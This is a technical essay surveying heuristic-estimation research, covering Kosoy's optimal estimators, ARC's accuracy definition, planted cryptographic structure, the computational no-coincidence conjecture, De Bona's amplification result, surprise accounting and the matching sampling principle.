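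The estimate of 63% is inaccurate whether the true answer is yes or no, but it is hard to see what a better guess would be. Hashing one input and finding that the output isn't all zeros lowers the estimate by only about 0.37 × 2⁻²⁵⁶, so lowering it by 2⁻¹²⁸ this way would take about 2¹²⁹ hashes. Christiano and colleagues say that any argument that revised the estimate by that much would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

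An ordinary hash function is therefore an easy case for an estimator, even though it is a cryptographic object. Cryptographers make the same default guess. When they analyse a system that uses a hash function, they often replace the function with a table of random outputs, called a random oracle. Nobody has an argument that would show this guess to be unreasonable for an ordinary hash function.

The difficulty appears when the hash function stays the same but someone chooses the target differently. Suppose a person picks a 256-bit string x, hashes it, and publishes the result t as the target. Some 256-bit input certainly hashes to t, but t looks like any other string, so the default estimate that such an input exists is still 63%.

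### The best guess an efficient program can make

"Reasonable" needs a definition, or any wrong answer could be excused as reasonable. Kosoy offers one, the optimal polynomial-time estimator, based on a fact about ordinary probability. Suppose someone draws x from a known distribution but reveals only some feature y of x. Of all the ways to estimate f(x) from y, the conditional expectation of f(x) given y has the smallest mean squared error. Kosoy keeps this idea of a best estimate but gives the estimator all of x and requires it to run in polynomial time.

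Formally, a problem consists of a sequence of distributions over strings, one for each size k, and a bounded function f. An efficient program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator for the problem if every other efficient program Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where x comes from the k-th distribution and ε(k) is negligible. P may have a large error, as long as no efficient rival has a noticeably smaller one. The full theory also allows other conditions on ε, and it allows programs to use random bits and an advice string, which here is a short hint that may depend on k but not on x.

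Under this definition, an optimal estimator's errors must be almost uncorrelated with the output of every efficient test. Suppose an efficient test S outputs +1 or −1, and the error f(x) − P(x) has an average product of 0.1 with S(x). Then adding 0.1 × S(x) to the estimate lowers the mean squared error by 0.1², or 0.01, so P was not optimal. Because the improvement is the square of the correlation, Kosoy's theorem has a square root in its bound. If P is within ε of the smallest possible squared error, the correlation between its error and any test is at most about √ε.

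Calibration follows in a similar way. Suppose the inputs for which the estimate of a yes-or-no question lies between 0.6 and 0.7 make up a fixed share of the distribution. Then, under some conditions on the allowed advice, the true frequency of "yes" among them is also between 0.6 and 0.7, up to a small error. Optimal estimates also resemble probabilities in that the estimates for two mutually exclusive events add up to an estimate for their union. The presumption of independence has a proved counterpart in one situation that Kosoy defines precisely, where learning one event gives no efficiently usable information about another. In that situation, the product of the two estimates is optimal for both events together.

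Whether such an estimator exists depends on how much help it gets. With advice of logarithmic length, every problem has one, provided that the excess error only has to shrink in a certain averaged sense as the running time grows. The proof is nearly trivial, since it uses the best short program for the problem as the advice and doesn't require any way of finding that program.

A more useful theorem covers problems for which one can efficiently generate random instances together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator runs every program up to some length l for a limited time on l⁴ generated instances, then uses the program with the smallest squared error. If l is 20, it tests about two million programs on 160,000 instances. Because l grows only logarithmically, the search stays within polynomial time. The estimator needs no advice beyond what the instance generator uses.

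This construction is inductive in ARC's sense, because it selects a program for having predicted well on examples and does not explain the answers. It would therefore not serve the purposes for which ARC wants a deductive estimator, however good its guesses were.

Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose the answer depends only on the size k and not on the string x. Constant-length advice could then give a program the answer for each k. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal among programs without advice must also do about as well as programs with constant-length advice, so it would have to be almost perfect. If no efficient program without advice can be almost perfect, no optimal estimator exists.

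When optimal estimators exist, any two of them, P₁ and P₂, nearly agree. The mean squared error of their average is the average of their two errors minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. If P₁ and P₂ often disagreed, their average would clearly beat both, and neither would be optimal.

The constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator for a hard-core bit, by Kosoy's bound on squared error. Any other optimal estimator must return a value very close to 1/2 on almost every input, so 1/2 is essentially the only answer that an efficient reasoner can justify.

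The definition addresses the objection that "reasonable" is only an excuse, but it has two limitations. First, an estimator is optimal only relative to a distribution of questions, and a single question does not come with one. For example, the number on one licence plate has a well-defined estimate only after someone specifies which other numbers might have appeared there. Second, Kosoy's estimators do not take arguments as input, so they do not show how to combine Alice's reason for a high estimate with Bob's reason for a low one.

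### ARC's attempt to define accuracy

ARC's 2024 paper deals with arguments directly, starting from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If a reasoner expects to raise an estimate after hearing the next argument, it should raise the estimate now. In the square-root example, an estimator given the digit of √101 estimates the sum at 90.5. Its prediction of what its estimate will be once it is also given the digit of √102 should be 90.5 too.

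Written as a formula, this requires the estimator to estimate its own output. Christiano and colleagues found two problems with this requirement. An estimator could meet it by recognising questions about itself and treating them as a special case, so meeting it would not show how the estimator handles other questions. The requirement also helps little in designing an estimator, because even its simplest consequence involves the estimator's own code.

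They therefore tried an objective version, which they call accuracy. Let Y be a quantity drawn from a distribution, G(Y) the estimate, and X a predictor, meaning some easily computed number that bears on Y. The estimator is X-accurate if

E[(Y − G(Y)) × X] = 0.

When X is the constant 1, X-accuracy means that the average error over the distribution is zero. For other predictors, it means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate cannot reduce the mean squared error. An estimator can have zero average error and still ignore a useful predictor. For example, let Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard normal variables. The estimate 3c₂ has zero average error, but it isn't c₁-accurate, because adding 2c₁ would make it exact.

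This requirement is much weaker than Kosoy's. An optimal estimator's errors must be almost uncorrelated with every efficient test, whereas ARC asked only that an estimator's errors be uncorrelated with a few predictors that the arguments supply. The estimator should also be self-accurate, meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with its own estimates. Linear regression meets these conditions in principle, because it finds the combination of predictors with the smallest mean squared error. The paper tests whether an efficient estimator can do the same on two problems.

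**Products of normal variables.** The first problem is to estimate the average product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero, given the covariance of each pair. An exact formula exists. For four variables, the average product is

Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃,

where Σ₁₂ is the covariance of the first two variables. Each term corresponds to one way of dividing the variables into pairs. There are three ways for four variables but 654,729,075 for twenty, and computing the sum exactly is #P-hard in general.

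An argument in this setting is a partial sum that is easy to compute. For example, one could divide twenty variables into five groups of four and include only pairings within groups. This covers 3⁵ = 243 terms, and their total is a product of five short sums. Each partial sum has zero average error and is self-accurate over random matrices whose off-diagonal covariances are independent standard normals.

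The difficulty is in combining two partial sums. Suppose they contain the same number of terms. If they have no terms in common, regression adds them. If they are identical, it averages them, and if they share half their terms, it multiplies each by 2/3 before adding. The correct weights depend on the size of the overlap, which the paper proves is #P-hard to compute. The proof turns a logical formula into two partial sums whose overlap equals the number of ways to satisfy the formula.

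This rules out an efficient exact merge by linear weights, unless #P-hard problems are easy. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient merge is exactly accurate either. They tried to achieve approximate accuracy by sampling pairings from one sum and checking how many belong to the other. This works when the sums are sufficiently different, but it can take exponentially long when they are nearly the same, such as when two enormous sums differ by a single term. A variant of regression might avoid the delay, but Christiano and colleagues expect it would lose self-accuracy. Whether any efficient method achieves both remains open.

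The permanent of a square matrix is the sum of all products that take one entry from each row and each column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Independence assumptions give three quick estimates of the permanent. One multiplies the row sums together and rescales the result, another does the same with the column sums, and a third uses only the sum of all the entries.

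For random matrices with independent standard normal entries, regression merges these three estimates accurately, and the weights are easy to compute. But the overall-sum estimate gets a negative weight, which produces absurd answers. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight zeros, the row and column estimates are both 0 and the merged estimate is about −0.0025, even though a matrix with no negative entries can't have a negative permanent. The paper doesn't find a natural way to correct this while keeping the estimator accurate.

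For matrices without negative entries, a natural way to merge the row and column estimates is to multiply them and divide by the overall-sum estimate. The overall-sum estimate ignores the rule that the entries must come from different rows and different columns, and the merged formula applies one correction factor for each half of that rule. The merged estimate can never be negative, but it isn't accurate. Across the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of zeros and ones, the average permanent is 0.5, while the average merged estimate is only about 0.41, if we count the estimate for the all-zeros matrix as 0.

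Accuracy therefore rules out an estimate that seems sensible and allows one that is sometimes impossible, so Christiano and colleagues concluded that it was the wrong definition. They describe the choice of distribution as perhaps the definition's greatest limitation, because they want estimates to depend on a state of knowledge rather than an arbitrary population of similar questions. They still believe that a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they had no satisfactory formal version of this principle.

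Neither test problem contains planted structure. Even without an adversary, nobody has defined "reasonable" as a requirement that is both precise and achievable for an estimator that has to merge arguments. This doesn't refute the reply to the cryptographic objection, but the reply currently depends on intuition in simple cases and on Kosoy's definition where a distribution is available.

### When half the circuits have planted structure

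Testing an estimator on a large set of circuits shows how useful a reasonable estimate is in practice. Suppose a tester builds many of the generator circuits described earlier, with 128-bit seeds and 256-bit targets, and tosses a coin for each one. If the coin lands heads, the tester picks a seed and uses the generator's output as the target; otherwise, the target is a random string. Let X be the number of seeds that produce the target. X is almost always 1 after heads and 0 after tails.

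If the generator is secure, no efficient estimator of X can do noticeably better than giving 1/2 for every circuit. That estimate is perfectly calibrated and its average error over the population is zero, but it is off by 1/2 on practically every circuit. An estimator can therefore meet both Kosoy's definition and ARC's requirement of zero average error without giving any information about which circuits have a planted seed.

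Even the estimate of 1/2 requires information about the coin, which is not in the circuits. The presumption of independence alone gives a default estimate of 2⁻¹²⁸ for X. If the tester had planted seeds in only 1% of the circuits, the best estimate would be 0.01, with an error of 0.99 on each circuit that has a planted seed. If the same circuit appeared in both populations, its best estimate would be different in each, which is the arbitrariness that troubled ARC.

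Kosoy proves that, under a condition on advice, an optimal estimator remains optimal when we reweight the inputs by an efficiently computable rule, although the permitted error grows if the rule gives more weight to rare inputs. For instance, 1/2 is still the best estimate if we keep only the circuits whose target begins with a 0. But reducing the planted share from 50% to 1% means discarding mostly planted circuits, and no efficient rule can identify them from the circuits alone.

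How much this matters depends on what the user has to decide. An insurer that covers a thousand of these circuits can plan on about 500 planted seeds, and the actual number will be between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time. A user who has to approve or reject one circuit learns only the base rate from the estimate, which can set a policy for all the circuits but can't justify treating any two differently. Suppose approving a planted circuit is 100 times as bad as rejecting a clean one. If half of the circuits are planted, the user should reject every one, including the clean ones. If only one in a thousand is planted, the user should approve every one, including those with planted seeds.

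The loss of accuracy is much smaller for some quantities. In the obfuscation example, a circuit is equally likely to output 1 on all 2ᵐ inputs or to output 0 on exactly one of them. The best estimate of the fraction of inputs on which it outputs 1 is 1 − 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾, and the error is only 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾. This error hardly matters to a user who wants the average over random inputs, but a user who needs to know whether the circuit ever outputs 0 still has only an even chance of guessing correctly.

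A reasonable estimate is also a poor guide when the other party knows more. In Kosoy's licence-plate example, a friend bets that the number is composite and offers odds of 10 to 1. At a 22% chance that the number is prime, the bet is worth taking, since a stake of 1 gains about 1.4 on average. The example specifies that the friend has no exceptional gift for mental arithmetic and has probably never seen the car before. But someone who planted the seeds can offer even odds that a circuit has a seed, choose only circuits where they know it does, and win every time against a user who relies on the estimate of 1/2. The user can become suspicious because of who made the offer, but an efficient estimator could not find grounds for that suspicion in the circuit.

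## The view that a hidden structure can be supplied as an explanation

Whoever planted a seed in a circuit can win bets against the estimator only because they know something that the circuit hides. They could also share what they know, since an estimator does not have to find its own arguments. Each of the impossibility results involves a secret that could serve as the argument:

- For the hard-core bit, the secret is the string x. The estimator computes f(x), checks that the result is y, and reads off the bit.
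- For the generator circuit, it is the seed, which the estimator can check by running the generator once.
- For the obfuscated circuit, it is the original circuit together with the random bits that the obfuscator used.

Cryptographers often call a secret of this kind a trapdoor. They assume that nobody can efficiently find it from the public information, but it exists and can be as short as 128 bits. On this view, cryptography can make an explanation infeasible to find, but it doesn't show that any program lacks one.

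An absence is harder to explain than an existence, because a single seed can show that something exists but no single input can show that something doesn't. If a circuit outputs 1 on all of its 2³⁰⁰ inputs, its designer may be able to show why. But some circuits might have such a property for no reason, and then no argument could help an estimator account for it. ARC conjectures that this does not happen, at least for one carefully chosen property.

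### The no-coincidence conjecture

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed an informal principle that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics always have a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* illustrates it with the digits of π. If 3 made up 11% of them instead of 10%, we would expect someone to be able to explain the excess, even if they could not prove it. In a real example, called Chebyshev's bias, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

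ARC formulated its own version in 2023 for reversible circuits, in which every gate is one-to-one, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time checking program V that receives a circuit C and an advice string π, such that:

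- for every circuit C with property P, some advice string of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept; and
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such advice string makes V accept.

For concreteness, ARC suggests random circuits with n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies to each group a gate chosen at random from the 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits.

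The smallest case has n = 1, with eight possible strings, four of which end in 0. Of the 40,320 ways to rearrange the eight strings, 576 send all four of these to strings ending in 1, so a random rearrangement has property P about 1.4% of the time. The property quickly becomes much rarer as n grows. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and if C behaves like a random permutation, each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros. Treating these events as independent gives the probability that none of them happens:

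(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a thousand inputs should break the property, and the chance that none does is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

An unlikely property can still occur in a large enough collection of circuits, so we also have to compare this chance with the number of circuits. For n = 20, specifying one of ARC's random circuits takes about 231,000 bits, so there are at most about 2²³¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Each has an estimated chance of about 2⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ of having property P. If circuits could have P only by luck, we should not expect even one circuit of this size to have it.

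Some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns n final zeros into n final ones. Its obvious structure explains the property, and ARC's conjecture amounts to the claim that every circuit with P has some structure that can be given as advice.

V is allowed to make mistakes, and some are unavoidable. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n with no apparent pattern. Only 2ⁿ different cases now matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating property P, so the estimated chance that the circuit has P rises to about 1/e, or 37%. ARC concludes that pointing out the untouched bits should be enough to make V accept, even though many such circuits lack P and a proof checker could never accept on these grounds.

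### Why the conjecture is about reversible circuits

ARC's first version used ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. This failed for two reasons. First, V could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if every output was 1, without any advice. Second, the property was often unsurprising, because many natural kinds of random circuit mostly compute constant functions. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 for three of its four possible inputs, so different inputs to a circuit can lead to the same values on every wire of a layer. No later layer can then separate them, and in a deep enough circuit nearly all inputs end up producing the same values.

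The second version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that the circuit never outputs n zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because even a circuit that behaves like a random function outputs n zeros only about once in 2ⁿ tries. But random circuits of this kind still tend to collapse to constants. Reversible gates solve this problem because they never map two different inputs to the same output.

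The chance estimate also requires random reversible circuits to behave like random permutations. *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a limited form of this. A random permutation is approximately k-wise independent if its outputs on any k distinct inputs are almost exactly as random as those of a truly random permutation. The paper shows that random three-bit gates acting on neighbouring wires achieve this at a depth roughly proportional to the number of wires and to k². On a two-dimensional grid, the depth need only grow with the square root of the number of wires, although the dependence on k is worse. Two-bit gates would not be enough, because they can only compute functions that are linear apart from some flipped bits.

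Approximate k-wise independence is weaker than pseudorandomness, because an efficient attacker can look at any polynomial number of outputs, and k would have to be larger than every polynomial to cover all such attacks. However, Gay and colleagues know of no efficient attack on a permutation built from small gates once it is approximately 4-wise independent, and earlier researchers conjectured that none exists. *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (2024) shows that if one-way functions exist, short reversible circuits can compute pseudorandom permutations. But those circuits follow a special design, so the result leaves open whether a typical random circuit is pseudorandom.

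Pairwise independence makes property P provably rare for the circuits that Gay and colleagues analyse. It implies that the number of inputs that break the property has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance of at most about 2ⁿ, so by Chebyshev's inequality the number is zero with probability at most about 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is much weaker than e^(−2ⁿ). Pseudorandomness alone would not show that the property is rare. A permutation could have the property and still pass every efficient test, because a tester would need about 2ⁿ tries to notice that no output ends in n zeros.

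### How the conjecture relates to NP and coNP

Deciding whether a circuit ever outputs 1 is an NP problem because every "yes" answer has a short certificate that anyone can check quickly, which is an input that produces a 1. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that would work for every circuit that never outputs 1, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one, which would mean that NP ≠ coNP.

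Deciding whether a reversible circuit has property P is at least as hard as deciding whether an ordinary circuit never outputs 1. Let D be an ordinary circuit with n input bits and one output bit. ARC builds a reversible circuit that takes three n-bit blocks, x, y and z. If D(x) = 1, it leaves all three unchanged. If D(x) = 0, it flips every bit of z. Property P concerns inputs where z is all zeros. Such an input breaks the property exactly when z stays the same, which means that D(x) = 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if D is unsatisfiable, meaning that it never outputs 1. (ARC's footnote gives the construction correctly but writes "satisfiable" in the conclusion.)

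If V had to reject every circuit without property P, its advice strings would be certificates of unsatisfiability, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. The conjecture requires V to reject only 99% of random circuits, which ARC considers a much weaker requirement. V could meet the conjecture's conditions and still accept every reversible circuit this construction produces, because random circuits almost never leave two thirds of their bits unchanged.

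The relationship also makes the conjecture hard to refute. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so a refutation would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. For now, critics can hope only for a refutation that relies on an unproved assumption, as cryptography does. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has property P by chance. ARC still thinks that someone could write down a specific V that probably works.

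### What a counterexample would need

A critic would have to show that every V that rejects 99% of random circuits also rejects some circuit that has property P. The natural approach is to hide property P in circuits that look random. But ordinary pseudorandomness is only known to fool efficient tests that receive no advice, and V does receive advice. V is a nondeterministic test, which means that it accepts a circuit if at least one advice string makes it accept.

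*Stretching Demi-Bits and Nondeterministic-Secure Pseudorandomness* (Tzameret and Zhang, 2023) develops Steven Rudich's 1997 theory of pseudorandomness against nondeterministic tests. A nondeterministic test can always recognise a generator's outputs, because it can guess the seed and run the generator to check. Rudich therefore required the test to certify randomness instead. To break what he called a demi-bits generator, a test must accept a noticeable share of truly random strings and reject every output of the generator. Guessing a seed doesn't help with this, because a random string has no seed.

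A demi-bits generator would not refute ARC's conjecture, because V only has to accept structured circuits and reject most random ones. It would rule out short advice showing that a circuit contains no planted seed, which might also be useful to an estimator. If G is a demi-bits generator, no polynomial-size checker with advice can correctly certify more than a negligible share of random targets y as having no seed. The estimator would then have to use its default guess, which is nearly always good for random targets. ARC's principle does not require an explanation for a fact that the default guess already predicts.

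Rudich's assumption is also much less tested than ordinary pseudorandomness. Tzameret and Zhang know of only one proposed construction for the stronger version of his assumption, and it relies on the subset-sum problem. They proved that a generator with one extra output bit can be stretched to produce nᶜ extra bits, for any c below 1. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) assumes longer outputs than this and acknowledges the gap.

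Facts with no known short proof do not refute the conjecture either. A set of informal research notes titled *refuting NCP* considers random logical formulas with many clauses. Such formulas are nearly always unsatisfiable, but standard ways of proving this usually take exponentially many steps. For example, suppose a formula has 100 variables and 1,000 random clauses of three variables each. A given assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. We should therefore expect the formula to be unsatisfiable, and there is no coincidence to explain. According to the notes, someone familiar with ARC's principle raised this kind of objection.

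### A short seed as advice

Tzameret and Zhang's remark about guessing seeds suggests an argument that many attempted counterexamples must fail. The argument appears to be unpublished, so it has not had the scrutiny of a published result.

Suppose an efficient program, called a sampler, turns a random seed into a circuit C with property P. The advice for C can be the sampler's code and the seed. V runs the sampler on the seed and accepts if the result is C. Let L be the number of bits needed to specify one of ARC's random circuits, and suppose the code and seed together take at most L − 8 bits. There are fewer than 2^(L−7) advice strings this short, and each leads V to accept at most one circuit. V therefore accepts fewer than one in 128 of the 2^L possible circuits, which is less than 1%.

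For n = 20, L is about 231,000. A designer who hides property P with a 256-bit key and a sampler of a few thousand bits therefore stays far below this limit. How well the key is hidden doesn't matter, because V only has to check it. The same V handles every sampler that is short enough and runs within its time limit.

```
Advice:  sampler code + seed   (at most L − 8 bits)
V:       run the sampler on the seed
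         accept if the output is exactly C
```

The argument has three gaps. First, some samplers, including many obfuscators, may use a seed longer than the description of the circuit they produce. There are then more possible seeds than circuits, so counting seeds no longer limits how many circuits V accepts. If the sampler provably always produces circuits with property P, V can require the proof as part of the advice. It then accepts only circuits with P, which are rare. This repair fails if the sampler only usually produces such circuits.

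Second, the sampler may need more time than V, which has to run within one fixed polynomial time limit. Tzameret and Zhang distinguish the cryptographic setting, where the test has enough time to run the generator, from a setting common in complexity theory, where it does not. In the second setting, a generator could fool even a test that guesses the seed. A critic could therefore try to construct, for each possible V, a slower sampler whose circuits all have property P and look random to V.

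Third, a circuit with property P may not come from any efficient sampler. The conjecture covers every circuit that has the property, however hard it is to find. *refuting NCP* raises the question of why the conjecture does not follow from counting alone, since so few circuits have the property. Because they are so few, each can be given a short name, which is its position in a list of them all. If at most one circuit in 2ⁿ has the property, the name is about n bits shorter than the circuit's description. But V would have to search an exponentially long list to turn the name back into a circuit, so the name is useless as advice.

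If the argument could be completed, the conjecture would be true for a disappointing reason, because this V never checks property P. It accepts any circuit that a short program can quickly print, including one that repeats the same layer throughout or one that leaves every input unchanged. The second violates property P as badly as possible, because every input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A short program that prints a circuit does not by itself show an estimator what the circuit does.

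ARC anticipated problems of this kind. It acknowledges that some V might use advice that can't naturally be interpreted as a description of structure, and says it would revise the conjecture if a clever trick made it trivial. It also thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than to be false for an unsatisfying reason.

### De Bona's amplification result

In March 2025, De Bona published *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, which examines how much the 99% figure matters. He proved that, under an extra assumption, any V that wrongly accepts 1% of the circuits without property P can be turned into one that wrongly accepts as small a share as we like.

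His method applies V twice. A circuit is mistaken if it lacks property P but V accepts it with some advice. Deciding whether a circuit is mistaken is an NP problem, because a certificate can combine that advice with an input that breaks property P. Deciding whether a circuit lacks property P is NP-complete, so an efficient conversion f maps mistaken circuits to circuits without P and all other circuits to circuits with P. The new checker accepts C only if V accepts both C and f(C), each with suitable advice. If C has property P, then so does f(C), and the new checker still accepts C. If C is mistaken, then f(C) lacks P, and V may reject f(C), in which case the new checker rejects C.

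De Bona's extra assumption, which he calls Reduction-Regularity, is that some conversion lets V catch at least a fixed share δ of its remaining mistakes in every round. After m rounds, V wrongly accepts at most 0.01 × (1 − δ)ᵐ of the circuits without property P. If δ is 10%, it takes 22 rounds to reduce the error from 1% to 0.1%. If each conversion squares the size of the circuit, the exponent in the running time doubles every round and is about four million times larger after 22 rounds. The checker still runs in polynomial time, but it would take far too long to use in practice.

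In the comments, a defender of the conjecture also questioned why the assumption should be true. The simplest conversions produce reversible circuits of the kind described above, which leave two thirds of their bits unchanged. A V that accepts all circuits of this form would accept f(C) every time, so it would never detect a mistake. De Bona suggests that converting through several intermediate problems would probably remove any recognizable structure, but if the last step produces circuits of this fixed form, the output will still have that structure.

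The result does not settle whether the conjecture is true. De Bona leans towards thinking it is false, and he expects the stronger version to make people somewhat less confident in the conjecture. The replies in *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* argue that the stronger version is still plausible as long as the computation V needs grows quickly as the permitted error shrinks. If it grew slowly enough, the error could be set below one over the number of circuits. V would then make no mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

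No proof, refutation or formal revision of the conjecture seems to have appeared by October 2026. Opinion is divided and rests mostly on intuition. *Refuting NCP* predicts that the principle will hold for many compressible systems for "dumb reasons" but fail in general. ARC no longer works on the conjecture directly, although its research agenda still depends partly on something like it. ARC has written that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change direction.

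### Valid arguments that mislead

An estimator that relies on supplied explanations also depends on whoever supplies them. Christiano and colleagues accept that a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and their treatment of Fermat's last theorem contains a real example. They estimate the chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Treating the relevant events as independent gives 2.8%. They then make four corrections:

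| Correction | New estimate |
|---|---|
| Checking the case a = 6 by hand | 2.3% |
| Ignoring multiples of smaller solutions | 1.4% |
| Allowing for where the powers crowd together | 1.7% |
| Allowing for remainders on division by 5 | 2.2% |

Fermat proved that there are no solutions, so the last two corrections moved the estimate away from the truth. They are still valid, and leaving them out would be arbitrary. But someone who wanted a high estimate could mention only those two, raising it from 2.8% to about 4.4%, and someone who wanted a low one could stop at 1.4%.

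A missing argument can change an estimate far more than this. For cubes, the same method gives a probability of nearly 1 that a solution exists. The missing argument is that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one by a particular algebraic formula. Since there are no small solutions, the estimate falls to 0.

In ordinary mathematics, a critic can look for arguments that the other side left out, but cryptography can make this impossible. Suppose a designer publishes 1,000 values of a one-way permutation and asks how many of the corresponding hard-core bits are 1. The default estimate is 500. The designer knows that the true number is 480 and reveals only the 480 inputs whose bits are 1, which anyone can verify. The estimator counts these 480 and still treats each of the other 520 bits as a coin toss, so its estimate rises to 480 + 260 = 740. Nobody else can correct this, because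 finding any of the remaining inputs would mean inverting the permutation.

Someone who knew how the designer had chosen what to reveal would guess that the other bits are all 0. That conclusion follows from the designer's behaviour rather than from the 480 inputs, and a deductive estimator has no obvious way to incorporate it. Asking people with opposing interests for arguments does not help either when only one of them holds the key.

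### Charging for an explanation

The Alignment Research Center has proposed surprise accounting, a way to score explanations that penalises unnecessary length and contrivance. The total surprise of a phenomenon is the surprise of the explanation plus the surprise that remains once we accept it, both measured in bits. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. The explanation's own surprise counts its free parameters, or the number of times something in it just happened to work out.

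ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The circuit has two halves that use the same inputs, and a final OR gate combines them. It outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. If we treat each output as a coin toss, this carries 256 bits of surprise. Noticing more of the structure lowers the total:

| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
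|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also match in a regular way | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half has an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs, which leaves the 256 × log₂(4/3) bits in the second row. The third row shows why an explanation's details have to count toward the total. Describing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits and removes only slightly more than that from what is left to explain, so the pattern is barely worth mentioning alone. Combined with the last pattern, it shows that one half always computes the opposite of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE.

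ARC also suggests that if an explanation's total surprise matches the amount of optimisation that went into producing the phenomenon, there is no reason to expect a better one, and the search can stop. The generator circuit fits this rule. A 256-bit target has 256 bits of surprise if we treat it as random. If it came from a 128-bit seed, stating the seed takes 128 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. The total surprise is then 128 bits, which matches the number of random bits that went into the target.

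Surprise accounting would also rule out uninformative advice consisting only of a sampler and a seed. For n = 20, property P has about 1.5 million bits of surprise. A program that only prints the circuit doesn't indicate which outputs end in zeros, so its length adds to the total without reducing the surprise of P. Requiring the advice to remove most of that surprise would bring the conjecture closer to what ARC wants. But this would need a formal rule for computing the remaining surprise, and such a rule would already be a large part of a heuristic estimator.

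Surprise accounting doesn't solve the problem of one-sided arguments. In the example with 1,000 hard-core bits, revealing one bit adds one bit to the explanation and removes one bit of surprise, so the designer's 480 inputs don't count as an explanation. The estimate is still 740. Surprise accounting compares explanations of something we have already observed, such as a circuit that outputs TRUE on every input, but here only the designer has observed the other 520 bits.

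## The view that estimators should aim to match sampling on random networks

Surprise accounting scores an explanation in bits. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton recalls that ARC's researchers made some progress with criteria of this kind but struggled to work out why an explanation should have to meet them. In 2025 ARC adopted a more practical test, under which an explanation is good enough if it lets an estimator predict a program's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

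This goal relaxes the standard where cryptography is the strongest obstacle, because the estimator no longer has to find a hidden seed that sampling would also miss. It also gives researchers a way to measure progress. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center explain that they previously had no benchmark for when a method was good enough, and that they can now compare a method with sampling by experiment or by proof.

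The test only requires an estimator to match sampling, but an estimator that uses a program's structure can do far better. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one report. An estimator that uses the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

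### The matching sampling principle

The formal statement concerns a program M_θ, where M is an architecture (such as a neural network of a certain shape) and θ is its list of parameters. The program takes a context c and a random input x. The goal is to estimate the average output over x for a given c.

According to the matching sampling principle, every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For every θ there is an advice string π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

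1. G takes at most a constant factor longer than running M_θ 1/ε² times.
2. Its mean squared error over random contexts satisfies E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
3. G is mechanistic.

The right-hand side of the inequality is the mean squared error of sampling with 1/ε² samples. If ε is 0.01, for example, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take. For a program that outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 1/4, so the mean squared error can be at most 0.000025, or a typical error of 0.005.

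Neyman and colleagues added the context c to close a loophole in their first version. Without c, there is only one average to estimate, and the advice could contain it. A 100-bit context gives 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, too many to list in the advice. They ask for accuracy only on average over contexts because c could be the code of another program, and accuracy for every c would then mean estimating the worst possible program with no advice about it.

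If θ is empty and c contains the weights of a network, the principle becomes a claim about random networks. The estimator gets no advice, and its error is averaged over random weights. ARC has made most of its progress on this case.
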